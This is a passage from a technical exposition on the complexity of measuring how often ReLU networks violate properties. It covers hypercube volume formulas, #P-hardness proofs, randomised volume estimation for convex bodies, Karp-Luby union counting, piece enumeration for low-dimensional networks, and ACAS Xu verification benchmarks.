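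Their proof does not assume that satisfiability takes exponential time. This may matter because two recent preprints they cite, not yet confirmed, announce a way to count the solutions of formulas with n variables and proportionally many clauses in time 2 to the power O(n/√log n). If this is correct, the exponential time hypothesis is false, and lower bounds on detecting rare violations no longer hold if they depend on it. The practical gain would be small, since √log n is only about 4 for a million variables. The results that assume only that NP and RP differ, including Sly's, would be unaffected.

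## Violation regions that are convex or unions of simple pieces

With real-valued inputs, the violations of a single threshold neuron form the part of a cube on one side of a hyperplane. Computing the volume of this region exactly is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can estimate it to within any chosen relative error, even when the volume is tiny. The algorithm works for any *convex* region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A second method extends it to unions of polynomially many convex regions.

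### The volume below a flat cut

Let each of n inputs be any real number from 0 to 1, and let an input be a violation if

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

with every coefficient positive. (If a coefficient is negative, we replace x by 1 − x, as with binary inputs.) For a set S of inputs, let |S| be its size and a(S) the sum of its coefficients. The volume of violations is then

1/(n! × a₁ × … × aₙ) × the sum of (−1)^|S| × max(0, b − a(S))ⁿ over all sets S.

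To see why, we first ignore the upper limit of 1 on each input. The region is then a corner piece, a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, with volume bⁿ/(n! × a₁ × … × aₙ). This piece may extend outside the cube, so we subtract the part where x₁ is above 1, which has the same shape with b − a₁ in place of b, and do the same for every other input. This subtracts twice any part where two inputs are above 1, so we add it back once, and we continue alternately subtracting and adding for larger sets of inputs.

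For coefficients 1 and 2, the number in front of the sum is 1/(2 × 1 × 2) = 1/4:

| Set S | Sign | Term for b = 1 | Term for b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | + | 1 | 4 |
| {x₁} | − | 0 | 1 |
| {x₂} | − | 0 | 0 |
| {x₁, x₂} | + | 0 | 0 |
| **Volume** | | **1/4** | **(4 − 1)/4 = 3/4** |

For b = 1, the region is a triangle with sides 1 and ½ that fits inside the square. For b = 2, the triangle has area 1, and a quarter of it lies outside the square.

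*Slices, Slabs, and Sections of the Unit Hypercube* (Marichal and Mossinghoff, 2008) gives this proof and traces the general formula to a 1979 note by Barrow and Smith. George Pólya had already solved a special case in his 1912 dissertation, for the slab between two parallel cuts equidistant from the cube's centre. *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (Cho and Kim, 2015) extends the formula to several cuts, though Cho and Kim expect it to become less useful as the number of cuts grows.

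The sum has 2ⁿ terms, or about 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, many sets have the same sum, and a table like the one for the knapsack count can group them. For the neuron with weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and violations at sums of at most 10, the formula gives

(10⁴ − 7⁴ − 5⁴ − 4⁴ − 3⁴ + 2⁴ + 1⁴) / 15,120 = 6,654/15,120,

or 44.0%, compared with 50% on binary inputs.

### Why the exact volume is #P-hard

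Dyer and Frieze (1988) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* that computing the volume of a polyhedron is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, the problem for which Valiant defined #P. This holds whether the polyhedron is described by its faces or its corners. Computing the volume is already #P-hard for a cube cut by a single hyperplane, and the formula above gives a short proof of this.

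Suppose the coefficients are whole numbers, and let b range from a whole number s to s + 1. No new set starts to contribute between these values, so the volume is a single polynomial in b of degree at most n, which we can recover from its values at n + 1 points. The coefficient of bⁿ, multiplied by n! × a₁ × … × aₙ, is the number of even-sized sets with a sum of at most s, minus the number of odd-sized ones. For example, with coefficients 1 and 2 and b between 1 and 2, four times the volume is b² − (b − 1)² = 2b − 1. The b² terms from the empty set and {x₁} cancel.

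To stop the sets from cancelling, we add a number M to every coefficient, where M is larger than the sum of all the original coefficients. A set of k inputs now has the sum kM plus its original sum. If b is between kM + s and kM + s + 1, the contributing sets are those with fewer than k inputs and those with exactly k inputs and an original sum of at most s. We know how many smaller sets there are, so we can subtract them to get the number of k-input sets with an original sum of at most s. Adding these numbers for all k gives the knapsack count, which is #P-complete. An exact volume oracle therefore yields the knapsack count after about n² queries. Like the earlier proof for binary inputs, this one relies on subtraction, so it does not rule out good estimates.

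### Estimating a volume through nested bodies

To estimate a volume too small for random sampling, we can place a sequence of bodies between the cube and the target, each filling a reasonable share of the one before, then estimate the shares separately and multiply them. In the example with coefficients 1 and 2, the region for b = 2 fills 3/4 of the square, and the region for b = 1 fills 1/3 of that, or 1/4 of the square.

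A sequence of 100 bodies, each half the volume of the one before, reaches a volume of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If we can draw independent random points from each body, about 66,000 per body are enough to estimate the product to within 10% at 99% confidence. That is 6.6 million points in total, compared with about 10³³ for sampling from the cube.

The difficulty is in drawing random points from a body that we know only through a *membership oracle*, which tells us whether a given point is inside. For a violation region, one run of the network answers this question. In 1989, Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found the first efficient method for convex bodies. As Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1991) explain in *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies*, it has four steps:

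1. **Round the body.** Stretch and shift the space so that the body K contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius r with the same centre, where r is polynomial in n. This changes the volume by a known factor.
2. **Build the sequence.** Enlarge K by the factor r, so that it covers the whole outer ball. Then shrink it by a factor of 1 − 1/n at a time until it is K again, each time keeping only the part inside the outer ball. Each body has at least a quarter of the volume of the one before.
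3. **Walk.** Divide space into a fine grid of small cubes and walk at random from cube to cube. At each step, stay put with probability ½. Otherwise, pick one of the 2n neighbouring cubes and move there if it meets a slightly enlarged version of the body. After enough steps, pick a random point in the current cube, discard it if it is outside the body, and otherwise record whether it is in the next smaller one.
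4. **Multiply.** Multiply the volume of the outer ball by all the estimated shares.

The main part of the proof shows that the walk needs only polynomially many steps before its position is almost uniformly random. A walk takes a long time to explore a body if a narrow neck connects two large parts. Convex bodies have no such necks. Dyer and colleagues make this precise with an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on the area of any surface that divides the body. The first step is necessary because a convex body can still be very long and thin.

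The algorithm also needs as input a ball inside the body and a ball containing it. Without them, the body could be tiny and anywhere in space, and no polynomial number of queries would find it.

### From n²³ to n³

The original method was far too slow to use. Dyer and colleagues bound its running time by that of solving about n²³ convex optimisation problems, or 10⁴⁶ for 100 inputs. Lovász and Vempala (2003), in *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n⁴) Volume Algorithm*, put the original method's total running time at about n²⁶ and reduced the exponent to 4. Jia, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, lowered the exponent to 3.5.

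By then, rounding the body was the slowest step. Cousins and Vempala's 2018 algorithm needs about n³/ε² membership queries for a relative error of ε if the body is already well rounded. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to round any convex body with about n³ queries, so the whole calculation takes about n³/ε² queries.

| Result | Exponent of n | Size for n = 100 |
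|---|---|---|
| Dyer and colleagues, 1991 | 23 | 10⁴⁶ |
| Lovász and Vempala, 2003 | 4 | 10⁸ |
| Jia and colleagues, 2020 | 3.5 | 10⁷ |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 10⁶ |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε², which alone is 100 for an error of 10%.

Liu and colleagues replace the walk on a grid with a particle that moves in straight lines, reflects off the boundary and changes direction at random times. In a body whose variance is at most κ in every direction, each sample takes about n²√κ questions, where earlier methods needed n²κ. They also prove that rounding cannot take much less than n³ questions. The best lower bound for computing the volume is about n² questions, so a faster algorithm may exist, but it would have to avoid rounding the body. Their preprint dates from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it.

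### Why a deterministic algorithm cannot do the same

A deterministic algorithm with only a membership oracle cannot come close to these guarantees. Suppose it queries N points, and the oracle returns "inside" for every point in a ball of radius 1 and "outside" for all others. The body could be the whole ball, or it could be the *convex hull* of the queried points in the ball, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The oracle's answers are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must return the same estimate.

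The hull is tiny compared to the ball. For each of its points v, draw the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to v. These smaller balls cover the hull. If a point x lies outside all of them, then the flat surface through x at right angles to the line from the centre has every v on the centre's side, so x isn't in the hull. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most ½ and so at most 1/2ⁿ of the full ball's volume. The hull therefore fills at most N/2ⁿ of the ball. For 100 inputs and a million questions, this is less than 10⁻²⁴, so the estimate is wrong by a factor of at least 10¹² for one of the two bodies. (Adding the 2n points where the axes meet the ball guarantees that both bodies contain a common inner ball, and hardly changes the numbers.)

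Elekes proved the first result of this kind in 1986. Bárány and Füredi then showed that the factor can grow roughly like (n/log n)ⁿ. Béla Bollobás devotes one of his lectures on volume to such bounds. The argument does not apply to randomised algorithms, because no one can construct the convex hull of the query points before the algorithm has chosen them.

A verifier can also read the network's weights, which are not available through a membership oracle. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that estimates, within relative error ε, the volume of a cube cut by a fixed number of constraints. Each constraint must set an upper limit on a sum of non-negative, monotone, convex functions of one input each. Examples are linear constraints with positive coefficients and limits on the distance from a corner of the cube.

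### Which networks have convex violation regions

A ReLU network has a convex violation region on any box where none of its neurons switches between on and off. There, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the inputs that violate a limit on the output are those on one side of a hyperplane. It is easy to check whether a first-layer neuron switches, because its weighted sum is largest and smallest at corners of the box that we can find from the signs of the weights. If no first-layer neuron switches, the sums in the second layer are also linear in the inputs, and we can check them the same way.

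The two-sensor alarm has such a box. When both sensors report at least ½, both hidden neurons are on and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. A violation is an output below ½. If we rescale each input to u = 2(1 − x), which runs from 0 to 1, the condition becomes u₁ + u₂ < 1. The formula gives a volume of ½, so half of the box is in violation. The box has area ¼, so the violating area is 1/8, as we found at the start. If the property limits several outputs, the region has several flat cuts and is still convex.

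*Input-convex networks* have this property on the whole cube, even though their neurons switch on and off. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and so is max(0, t) when t is a convex function of the input. A ReLU network is therefore input-convex if all its weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative. The first layer's weights can have any sign.

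For such a network, the inputs with an output of at most t form a convex set. With two hidden neurons, for example, we can build

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

The inputs with y ≤ ½ form a diagonal band that fills 3/4 of the square.

If the violations are the inputs with low outputs, we can also find a violation efficiently by solving a linear program. We replace each neuron with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least the neuron's weighted sum, and minimise the output. Because later weights are non-negative, lowering a variable never raises the output, so the program's minimum is the network's true minimum. If this minimum is below t, the region contains a small ball near the minimising input. The region also lies inside a known ball that contains the cube, so the FPRAS for convex bodies then applies.

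### The other side of the threshold

Now suppose the violations are the inputs with *high* outputs. In the example, the inputs with y > ½ form two separate triangles in opposite corners of the square, so the region is no longer convex. With more inputs, deciding whether the region contains any point is NP-hard.

To see this, take the NP-hard problem from Sly's proof, in which as many of a graph's links as possible have to run between two groups of its points. Give the network one input for each point and let

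y = the sum of |xᵤ − xᵥ| over all links.

This network is input-convex and has two hidden neurons per link. If every input is 0 or 1, y is the number of links between the two groups. A convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so y exceeds k − ½ somewhere in the cube exactly when some division has at least k links between the groups.

When three points are all linked to each other, y is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. It exceeds 1.5 on 15.6% of the cube. It never exceeds 2.5, because no division of the points into two groups puts all three links between the groups.

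If the network's output exceeds the threshold at any corner, it also does so at nearby inputs, so deciding whether the volume above the threshold is zero is also NP-hard. That volume therefore has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, although the volume below the threshold in the same network has one. Subtracting an estimate of the volume below the threshold from 1 does not help when violations are rare. If they fill a billionth of the cube, an estimate of the rest to within 0.1% cannot show whether there are any.

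### Counting a union

Many violation regions consist of several simple pieces. For binary inputs, the standard example is a formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of literals. Finding a satisfying assignment is easy, but exact counting is #P-complete, as in Valiant's example of counting the assignments that make a formula false. Adding up the number of assignments that satisfy each term is easy, but it counts an assignment more than once if it satisfies several terms.

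Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to correct for the overlaps in 1983. Take the formula x₁ or (x₂ and x₃). The first term has four satisfying assignments and the second has two:

| Term | Assignment x₁x₂x₃ | In an earlier term? | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100 | no | yes |
| x₁ | 101 | no | yes |
| x₁ | 110 | no | yes |
| x₁ | 111 | no | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 011 | no | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 111 | yes | no |

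The algorithm draws a random row by picking a term with probability proportional to its size and then a random assignment within it. The draw counts if no earlier term includes that assignment. On average, five in six draws count, so the size of the union is 6 × 5/6 = 5.

If the formula has m terms, each satisfying assignment appears in at most m rows and is counted in exactly one of them, so each random draw is counted with probability at least 1/m. About 660 × m draws are enough for a relative error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, even if only one assignment in 10³⁰ satisfies the formula.

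In *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, Bringmann and Friedrich (2008) extend this method to volumes. They prove that the volume of a union of m pieces has an FPRAS if, for each piece, we can efficiently test whether a point is inside, compute the volume and draw a random point. Their version, based on a later algorithm by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras, tries random pieces until one contains the sampled point, instead of checking all the earlier pieces. This takes m/k attempts on average, where k is the number of pieces that contain the point. In the example, the four assignments in only one term take two attempts on average, and 111 takes one. The average over the six rows is 5/3, and multiplying by 6/2 gives 5 again.

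The method needs only approximate answers to the three questions, so it also covers unions of convex bodies. However, for a final error of 10% with 100 bodies, the proof requires each body's volume to be correct to about two parts in a million. For boxes, all three answers are exact, and the running time grows only like the number of inputs times m/ε². Computing the exact volume of the union is #P-hard even when all the boxes share a corner.

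An input-convex network with several outputs can produce such a union. If an input is a violation when *any* of m outputs falls below its limit, the region is a union of m convex sets. (If the boxes on which no neuron switches divide up the domain without overlapping, it is enough to add their violating volumes.)

### When several unions must hold at once

The guarantee does not hold for intersections of unions. Bringmann and Friedrich show this with *co-boxes*, which are cubes with a box cut out of one corner. Each co-box is a union of simple slabs and can represent a clause without negations. The co-box for the clause (x₁ or x₂) is the cube without the part where both inputs are below ½. If we read values above ½ as true, a point in the intersection of all the co-boxes corresponds to a satisfying assignment.

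For example, the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) removes two boxes of volume 1/4 that overlap in a cube of volume 1/8. This leaves a volume of 5/8, which matches the formula's five solutions among eight assignments. In general, the remaining volume times 2ⁿ is the number of solutions, so Roth's result on formulas without negations implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate this volume even very roughly unless NP = BPP.

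| Bodies | Volume of the union | Volume of the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | #P-hard, FPRAS exists | easy |
| Co-boxes | easy | #P-hard, no FPRAS unless NP = BPP |
| Convex bodies | #P-hard, FPRAS exists | #P-hard |

We can turn an intersection of unions into one large union by intersecting one piece from each, for every possible combination. For 20 clauses with three literals each, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, and the number of draws grows with the number of pieces.

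An intersection of convex bodies is convex, but Bringmann and Friedrich point out that the FPRAS may still not apply. Separate membership oracles for the bodies do not provide a point in their intersection, let alone a ball inside it. For explicit linear inequalities, a linear program can find such a point. If no such point is known, sampling from the smallest body still estimates the intersection's volume with a small additive error, measured as a fraction of the smallest body's volume.

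### Too many pieces, or pieces that are hard to find

Every violation region of a ReLU network is a union of convex pieces, because each activation pattern gives a set of linear inequalities, but there may be exponentially many pieces. One example uses the hat function h from the earlier volume construction, which is positive in the middle third of the range from 0 to 1 and zero elsewhere. If the violations are the inputs for which h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) is 0, they form 2ⁿ separate cubes. The line between points in two different cubes crosses a middle third, so no convex piece can include both points. With 100 inputs, the network needs only 300 hidden neurons, but any list of convex pieces that covers the violations has at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

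The volume in this example is still easy to compute because the inputs don't affect each other, so it is (2/3)ⁿ. Having many pieces makes the Karp–Luby method impractical, but it doesn't by itself make the volume hard to compute. The volume becomes hard to compute when we add the clause neurons, which keep only the cubes that correspond to solutions of a formula.

A violation region can be hard to analyze even if it has few pieces. If the formula has at most one solution, the region is either empty or a single small cube, but Valiant and Vazirani's method for isolating a single solution implies that no efficient algorithm can tell which case holds unless NP = RP. The Karp–Luby method needs a list of the pieces, and for a general ReLU network, finding even the first piece can be as hard as finding a violation.

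## Networks with one input or a few

When the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, we can list every piece of the domain on which the network is linear and add up the violating volumes in polynomial time. If either number can grow, the number of pieces can become exponential, and exact counting is #P-hard even for a network with one input and a few neurons per layer.

### Pieces of a network with one hidden layer

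Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a flat cut through the input space. With two inputs, the cuts are straight lines. The n-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it has at most n segments. Each segment splits one existing piece of the plane in two, so the line adds at most n pieces. The plane starts as one piece, so 32 neurons divide it into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529 pieces.

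The same argument works with more inputs, because the earlier cuts divide each new cut into parts, and each part splits one piece. For d inputs and n neurons, the number of pieces is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons.

| Inputs | Neurons | On/off patterns | Pieces, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 33 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 529 |
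| 5 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2,369,936 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

For fixed d, the bound grows like nᵈ, so most on/off patterns never occur. Ferlez and Shoukry use this in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* to verify networks with one hidden layer. Their method uses a known algorithm to go through the pieces without trying all 2ⁿ patterns, and it solves one linear program per output condition on each piece. For a fixed number of inputs, the total time is polynomial in the number of neurons.

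To measure violations instead of finding one, we replace the linear program with a volume calculation. When d is fixed, we can compute the corners of the convex violating region in each piece, cut the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and add up their volumes exactly. In the earlier example |x₁ − x₂|, where outputs above ½ are violations, each of the two pieces contains a violating triangle of area 1/8, so the total violating area is 1/4.

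We can also count the violations on a grid. Alexander Barvinok showed in 1994 how to count the whole-number points in such a region in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. We only have to avoid counting a grid point twice when it lies on the border between two pieces.

### What depth adds

In a deeper network, the second layer's neurons receive linear functions of the inputs within each of the first layer's pieces, so they also switch along flat cuts. Each piece can therefore split into about nᵈ smaller ones, and the third layer can split each of those again. With two inputs and 32 neurons per layer, the bound is 529 pieces for one hidden layer, 279,841 for two and about 148 million for three.

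*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm for networks of any depth. For each piece, the algorithm stores the defining inequalities and the linear function the network computes there. It then cuts the piece along the next layer's switching surfaces and uses a linear program to discard parts with no volume. For L hidden layers, the running time is n to the power Ld, times a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The same volume calculation then gives exact violation rates, in polynomial time if L and d are fixed.

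The exponent quickly makes this impractical. A network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the shape of the ACAS Xu networks, has up to 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces by this bound, which is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns but still too many to list.

Real networks can have exponentially many pieces even with one input. The function

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output back into the same function doubles the number of rises and falls. After 50 repetitions, a network with only 100 hidden neurons has 2⁵⁰ pieces, about 10¹⁵.

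Some deep architectures avoid this growth. Ferlez and Shoukry study *two-level lattice* networks, which take the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minima. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. There are 190 pairs of functions in a network with 20 linear functions, so if it has two inputs, it has at most 18,146 pieces, however many layers it uses to compute the minima and maxima. But a lattice network has to store every linear function that appears in its output, so converting the 100-neuron example to this form would require about 10¹⁵ linear functions.

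### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

For a network with d = 10 inputs and n = 1,000 neurons, an algorithm that takes nᵈ steps would need 10³⁰ steps, while one that takes 2ᵈ × n³ steps would need about 10¹². A problem is called *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if it has an algorithm of the second kind, whose running time is at most a function of d multiplied by a fixed power of n.

Froese and colleagues show that verification probably has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of choosing one point of each colour in a graph with k colours, so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. They translate this into a verification problem with one network input for each colour, so a small k gives a network with few inputs.

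Each point of the graph gets a whole number, and no two pairs of points have the same sum. Suppose the red points are 1 and 2, the blue points are 4 and 8, and there are links between 1 and 8 and between 2 and 4. The network adds three kinds of narrow spike, each with a peak of 1:

- One for the first input, at 1 and 2.
- One for the second input, at 4 and 8.
- One for the sum of both inputs, at 9 and 6, which are the sums for the two links.

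The input (1, 8) gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The input (1, 4) gives 2, because its sum of 5 does not belong to a link. If outputs above 2 are violations, a violating input must lie on all three spikes, so violations exist only near the two linked pairs.

With k colours, the output exceeds k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 only near a choice of points that are all linked to one another. The translation uses three hidden neurons for each point and three for each link. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the graph problem has no algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to k, so the same holds for verification, with the number of inputs in place of k. If ETH is false, it may still be true that verification is fixed-parameter tractable only if the graph problem is, and no fixed-parameter algorithm for the graph problem is known.

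In this construction, the spikes have the same shape around every suitable choice, so each choice produces a violating region of the same volume. In the example, each link adds an area of 5/288. Dividing the exact violating volume by the volume per choice gives the number of suitable choices, and even a relative-error estimate of the violating volume shows whether there are any.

Depth must also stay in the exponent. Froese and colleagues prove that, under ETH, the exponent for networks with one input must grow in proportion to the number of layers. Their network receives a single k-digit number and reads one digit per layer. Dividing the digits among d inputs reduces the number of layers needed to read them to about k/d, so a network can make up for fewer inputs with more layers.

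### Counting pieces is a different problem

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting a network's pieces is #P-hard when the number of inputs is not fixed, even with one hidden layer. They find six definitions of a piece in the literature, and the result holds for all of them. The definitions can give different counts. For example, the function max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)) consists of three linear functions, but the network they draw for it has eight on/off patterns.

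The hardness comes from a 1986 theorem by Nathan Linial on counting the regions into which hyperplanes divide space. The earlier network that adds |xᵤ − xᵥ| over all links of a graph illustrates the idea. Any input with no ties gives each link a direction, from the larger value to the smaller. These directions cannot form a loop, because the values decrease at every step and so cannot return to the starting value. Each piece of the network corresponds to one way of directing the links without forming a loop. If three points are all linked to each other, six of the eight ways to direct the links have no loop, so the network has six pieces. Counting the loop-free ways for a general graph is #P-complete.

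But the number of pieces is a poor guide to how hard it is to count violations. The output of this network is never negative, so the property "the output is at least 0" has no violations, even though counting the network's pieces is #P-hard. A single ReLU neuron has only two pieces, but computing the exact volume on one side of its cut is #P-hard when the number of inputs can grow.

The decision problems also differ in difficulty for networks with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether such a network has more than one piece, by checking whether the bends of neurons that share a cut cancel out. Finding a violation in such a network is NP-hard. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of pieces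 to within an exponential factor.

### A formula's variables in a single number

If a network may have any number of layers, one input is enough to make counting hard. Bournez and colleagues show this with only three neurons per layer. They store a whole assignment in one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes

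1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

Ordinary binary digits would not work because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½. In the base-4 code, x lies between ¼ and ½ if its first digit is 1, and between ¾ and 1 if its first digit is 3. The network's output can therefore change gradually between ½ and ¾, from its value for a 1 to its value for a 3.

Two neurons carry the number x and a flag p, which starts at 0, and the third is for intermediate results. The network checks one clause at a time:

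1. Replace p by ¾ + p/4, which marks the clause as not yet satisfied.
2. Read the first digit of x. If it makes a literal in the clause true and p is still at least ¾, subtract ¾ from p.
3. Move that digit to the end of x and read the next one.

After the network has read all n digits, x is back to its original value and the next clause can begin. Take the formula (v₁ or not-v₂) and (not-v₁ or v₂) and the assignment "true, false":

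| Step | Digit | Makes a literal true? | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read v₁ | 1 | yes | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read v₂ | 3 | yes | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open clause 2 | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read v₁ | 1 | no | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| Read v₂ | 3 | no | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The final flag is ¾, or 0.30 in base 4. Each 3 marks a clause that failed, with the last clause first. The other three assignments give

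| Assignment | x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | 5/16 | 0 |
| false, true | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| false, false | 15/16 | 0 |

The output is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. If the domain is the set of 2ⁿ coded numbers and an output of 0 is a violation, the violations match the formula's solutions one to one. Counting violations is therefore #P-complete for networks with three neurons per layer.

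Bournez and colleagues also state that deciding whether more than half of the coded inputs give 0 is PP-complete. Their proof starts from formulas with three-literal clauses, for which the majority problem is too easy to prove PP-completeness. Starting from clauses of unlimited length works instead, because the network reads every variable for every clause.

### From coded inputs to the whole interval

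So far, the domain contains only numbers with the right digits. Other numbers between 0 and 1 do not represent any assignment, but the network may still output 0 for them. Bournez and colleagues detect these numbers with a gadget they call *fractal* because it applies the same function repeatedly at smaller and smaller scales.

In its ideal form, the function F removes the first base-4 digit of its input if that digit is 1 or 3, and otherwise returns 1. Since F(1) = 1, later applications leave the value at 1. For example, F maps 7/16 to 3/4, and then 3/4 to 0. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ⁿ coded numbers.

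A ReLU network cannot reproduce F's jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the construction replaces each jump with a steep slope of width ε just below it. These slopes create false zeros. With two variables, the points ¼ − ε/4 and ¼ − 3ε/4 also end at 0, because the slope takes them to ¼ and ¾.

A second gadget turns these near misses into proper codes before the network checks the clauses. The network then adds the fractal gadget's result to the number of failed clauses. The output is 0 at the code of any solution to the formula, and at least ½ everywhere if there is no solution. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the fractal gadget's result to the end, so deciding whether any number in the interval gives 0 is NP-complete with four neurons per layer.

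The slopes must be very steep because later layers can magnify small differences exponentially. Even for two variables and two clauses, the proof sets ε to 4⁻²⁰, about 10⁻¹². The number of digits in ε is still polynomial in the size of the formula.

The counting and majority questions remain open when inputs can be any real numbers, because repairing near misses makes the count wrong. In the example, the repair turns both false zeros near ¼ into the code for "true, true". This assignment satisfies the formula, so the network outputs 0 at three points for a single solution.

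We can avoid these copies by using an evenly spaced grid. Let the domain be all multiples of 1/4ⁿ from 0 to 1, and let ε be smaller than this spacing. Then no grid point falls strictly inside a slope, so the fractal gadget gives 0 for the coded numbers and 1 for all others. The clause check is never negative, so the sum is 0 only for solutions. Counting violations on this grid is therefore #P-complete with one input and four neurons per layer.

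### Derivation: violating length with seven neurons per layer

For real inputs, we can also measure the total length of the violating intervals. The earlier construction with equal cubes gave each variable its own input, but a slightly wider network can extract all the variables from one input.

Start with u = x. As before, read u as false if it lies in [0, 1/3] and as true if it lies in [2/3, 1], and penalise the values in between. To get the next variable, replace u by

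T(u) = 3u − 3·max(0, u − 1/3) − 3·max(0, u − 2/3),

which stretches each outer third to the full interval and reverses the right-hand one. The reading function b and the penalty h from the earlier construction bend at 1/3, ½ and 2/3. Together with u itself, this takes four neurons per layer. Three more carry the original x, the number of true literals in the current clause, and a running total.

At every step, the network adds the penalty h(u) to the running total. At the end of a clause with t true literals, it adds max(0, 1 − t) and starts again from u = x. Nothing ever reduces the running total, so it ends at 0 only if every u was in an outer third and every clause has a true literal. If a final total of 0 is a violation, each solution gives one interval of length 1/3ⁿ, and

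violating length = (number of satisfying assignments) / 3ⁿ.

For the two-variable formula, the violations fill the intervals from 0 to 1/9 and from 2/3 to 7/9, which have a total length of 2/9. Computing the length exactly is therefore #P-hard for networks with one input and seven neurons per layer, and it has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. This leaves open Bournez and colleagues' question about the number of zeros in a narrower network.

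### One or two neurons per layer

With one neuron per layer, the problem is easy at any depth. Each layer multiplies a single number by a constant, adds another constant and replaces negative results with 0. Each layer therefore preserves or reverses the order of its inputs, though it can make some of them equal, so the network's output either never falls or never rises as the input grows. Bournez and colleagues show that such a network with L layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces.

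If the property sets a limit on the output, the violations form a single interval. Its length is the difference between its endpoints, which also determine how many points of an even grid it contains. We can count coded inputs in the interval by comparing their digits with those of the endpoints.

| Neurons per layer | Find a violation among coded inputs | Find one in [0, 1] | Count coded violations |
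|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | open | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open | #P-complete |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that two neurons per layer are enough for NP-hardness. With three neurons per layer, their method has none to spare for carrying the fractal gadget's result past the clause checks. They tried storing the result in the flag p, but then inputs just below those whose first digit is 3 can produce wrong answers.

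## What a quantitative guarantee costs on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the standard test case for neural network verifiers. Its networks have only five inputs but may have too many linear pieces to list, so researchers have tried several other methods on them, whose guarantees differ in strength.

### Forty-five networks and two properties

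ACAS Xu has 45 ReLU networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time ranges. Network 2_7, for example, is for the second advisory and the seventh time range. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict" and four turns. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

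Most measurements concern two properties from the *Reluplex* paper:

- **φ₂:** if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score.
- **φ₃:** if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Tools now routinely find a violation in these networks or prove that there is none. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), tools typically needed 1 to 30 seconds per ACAS Xu question. The contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 such questions.

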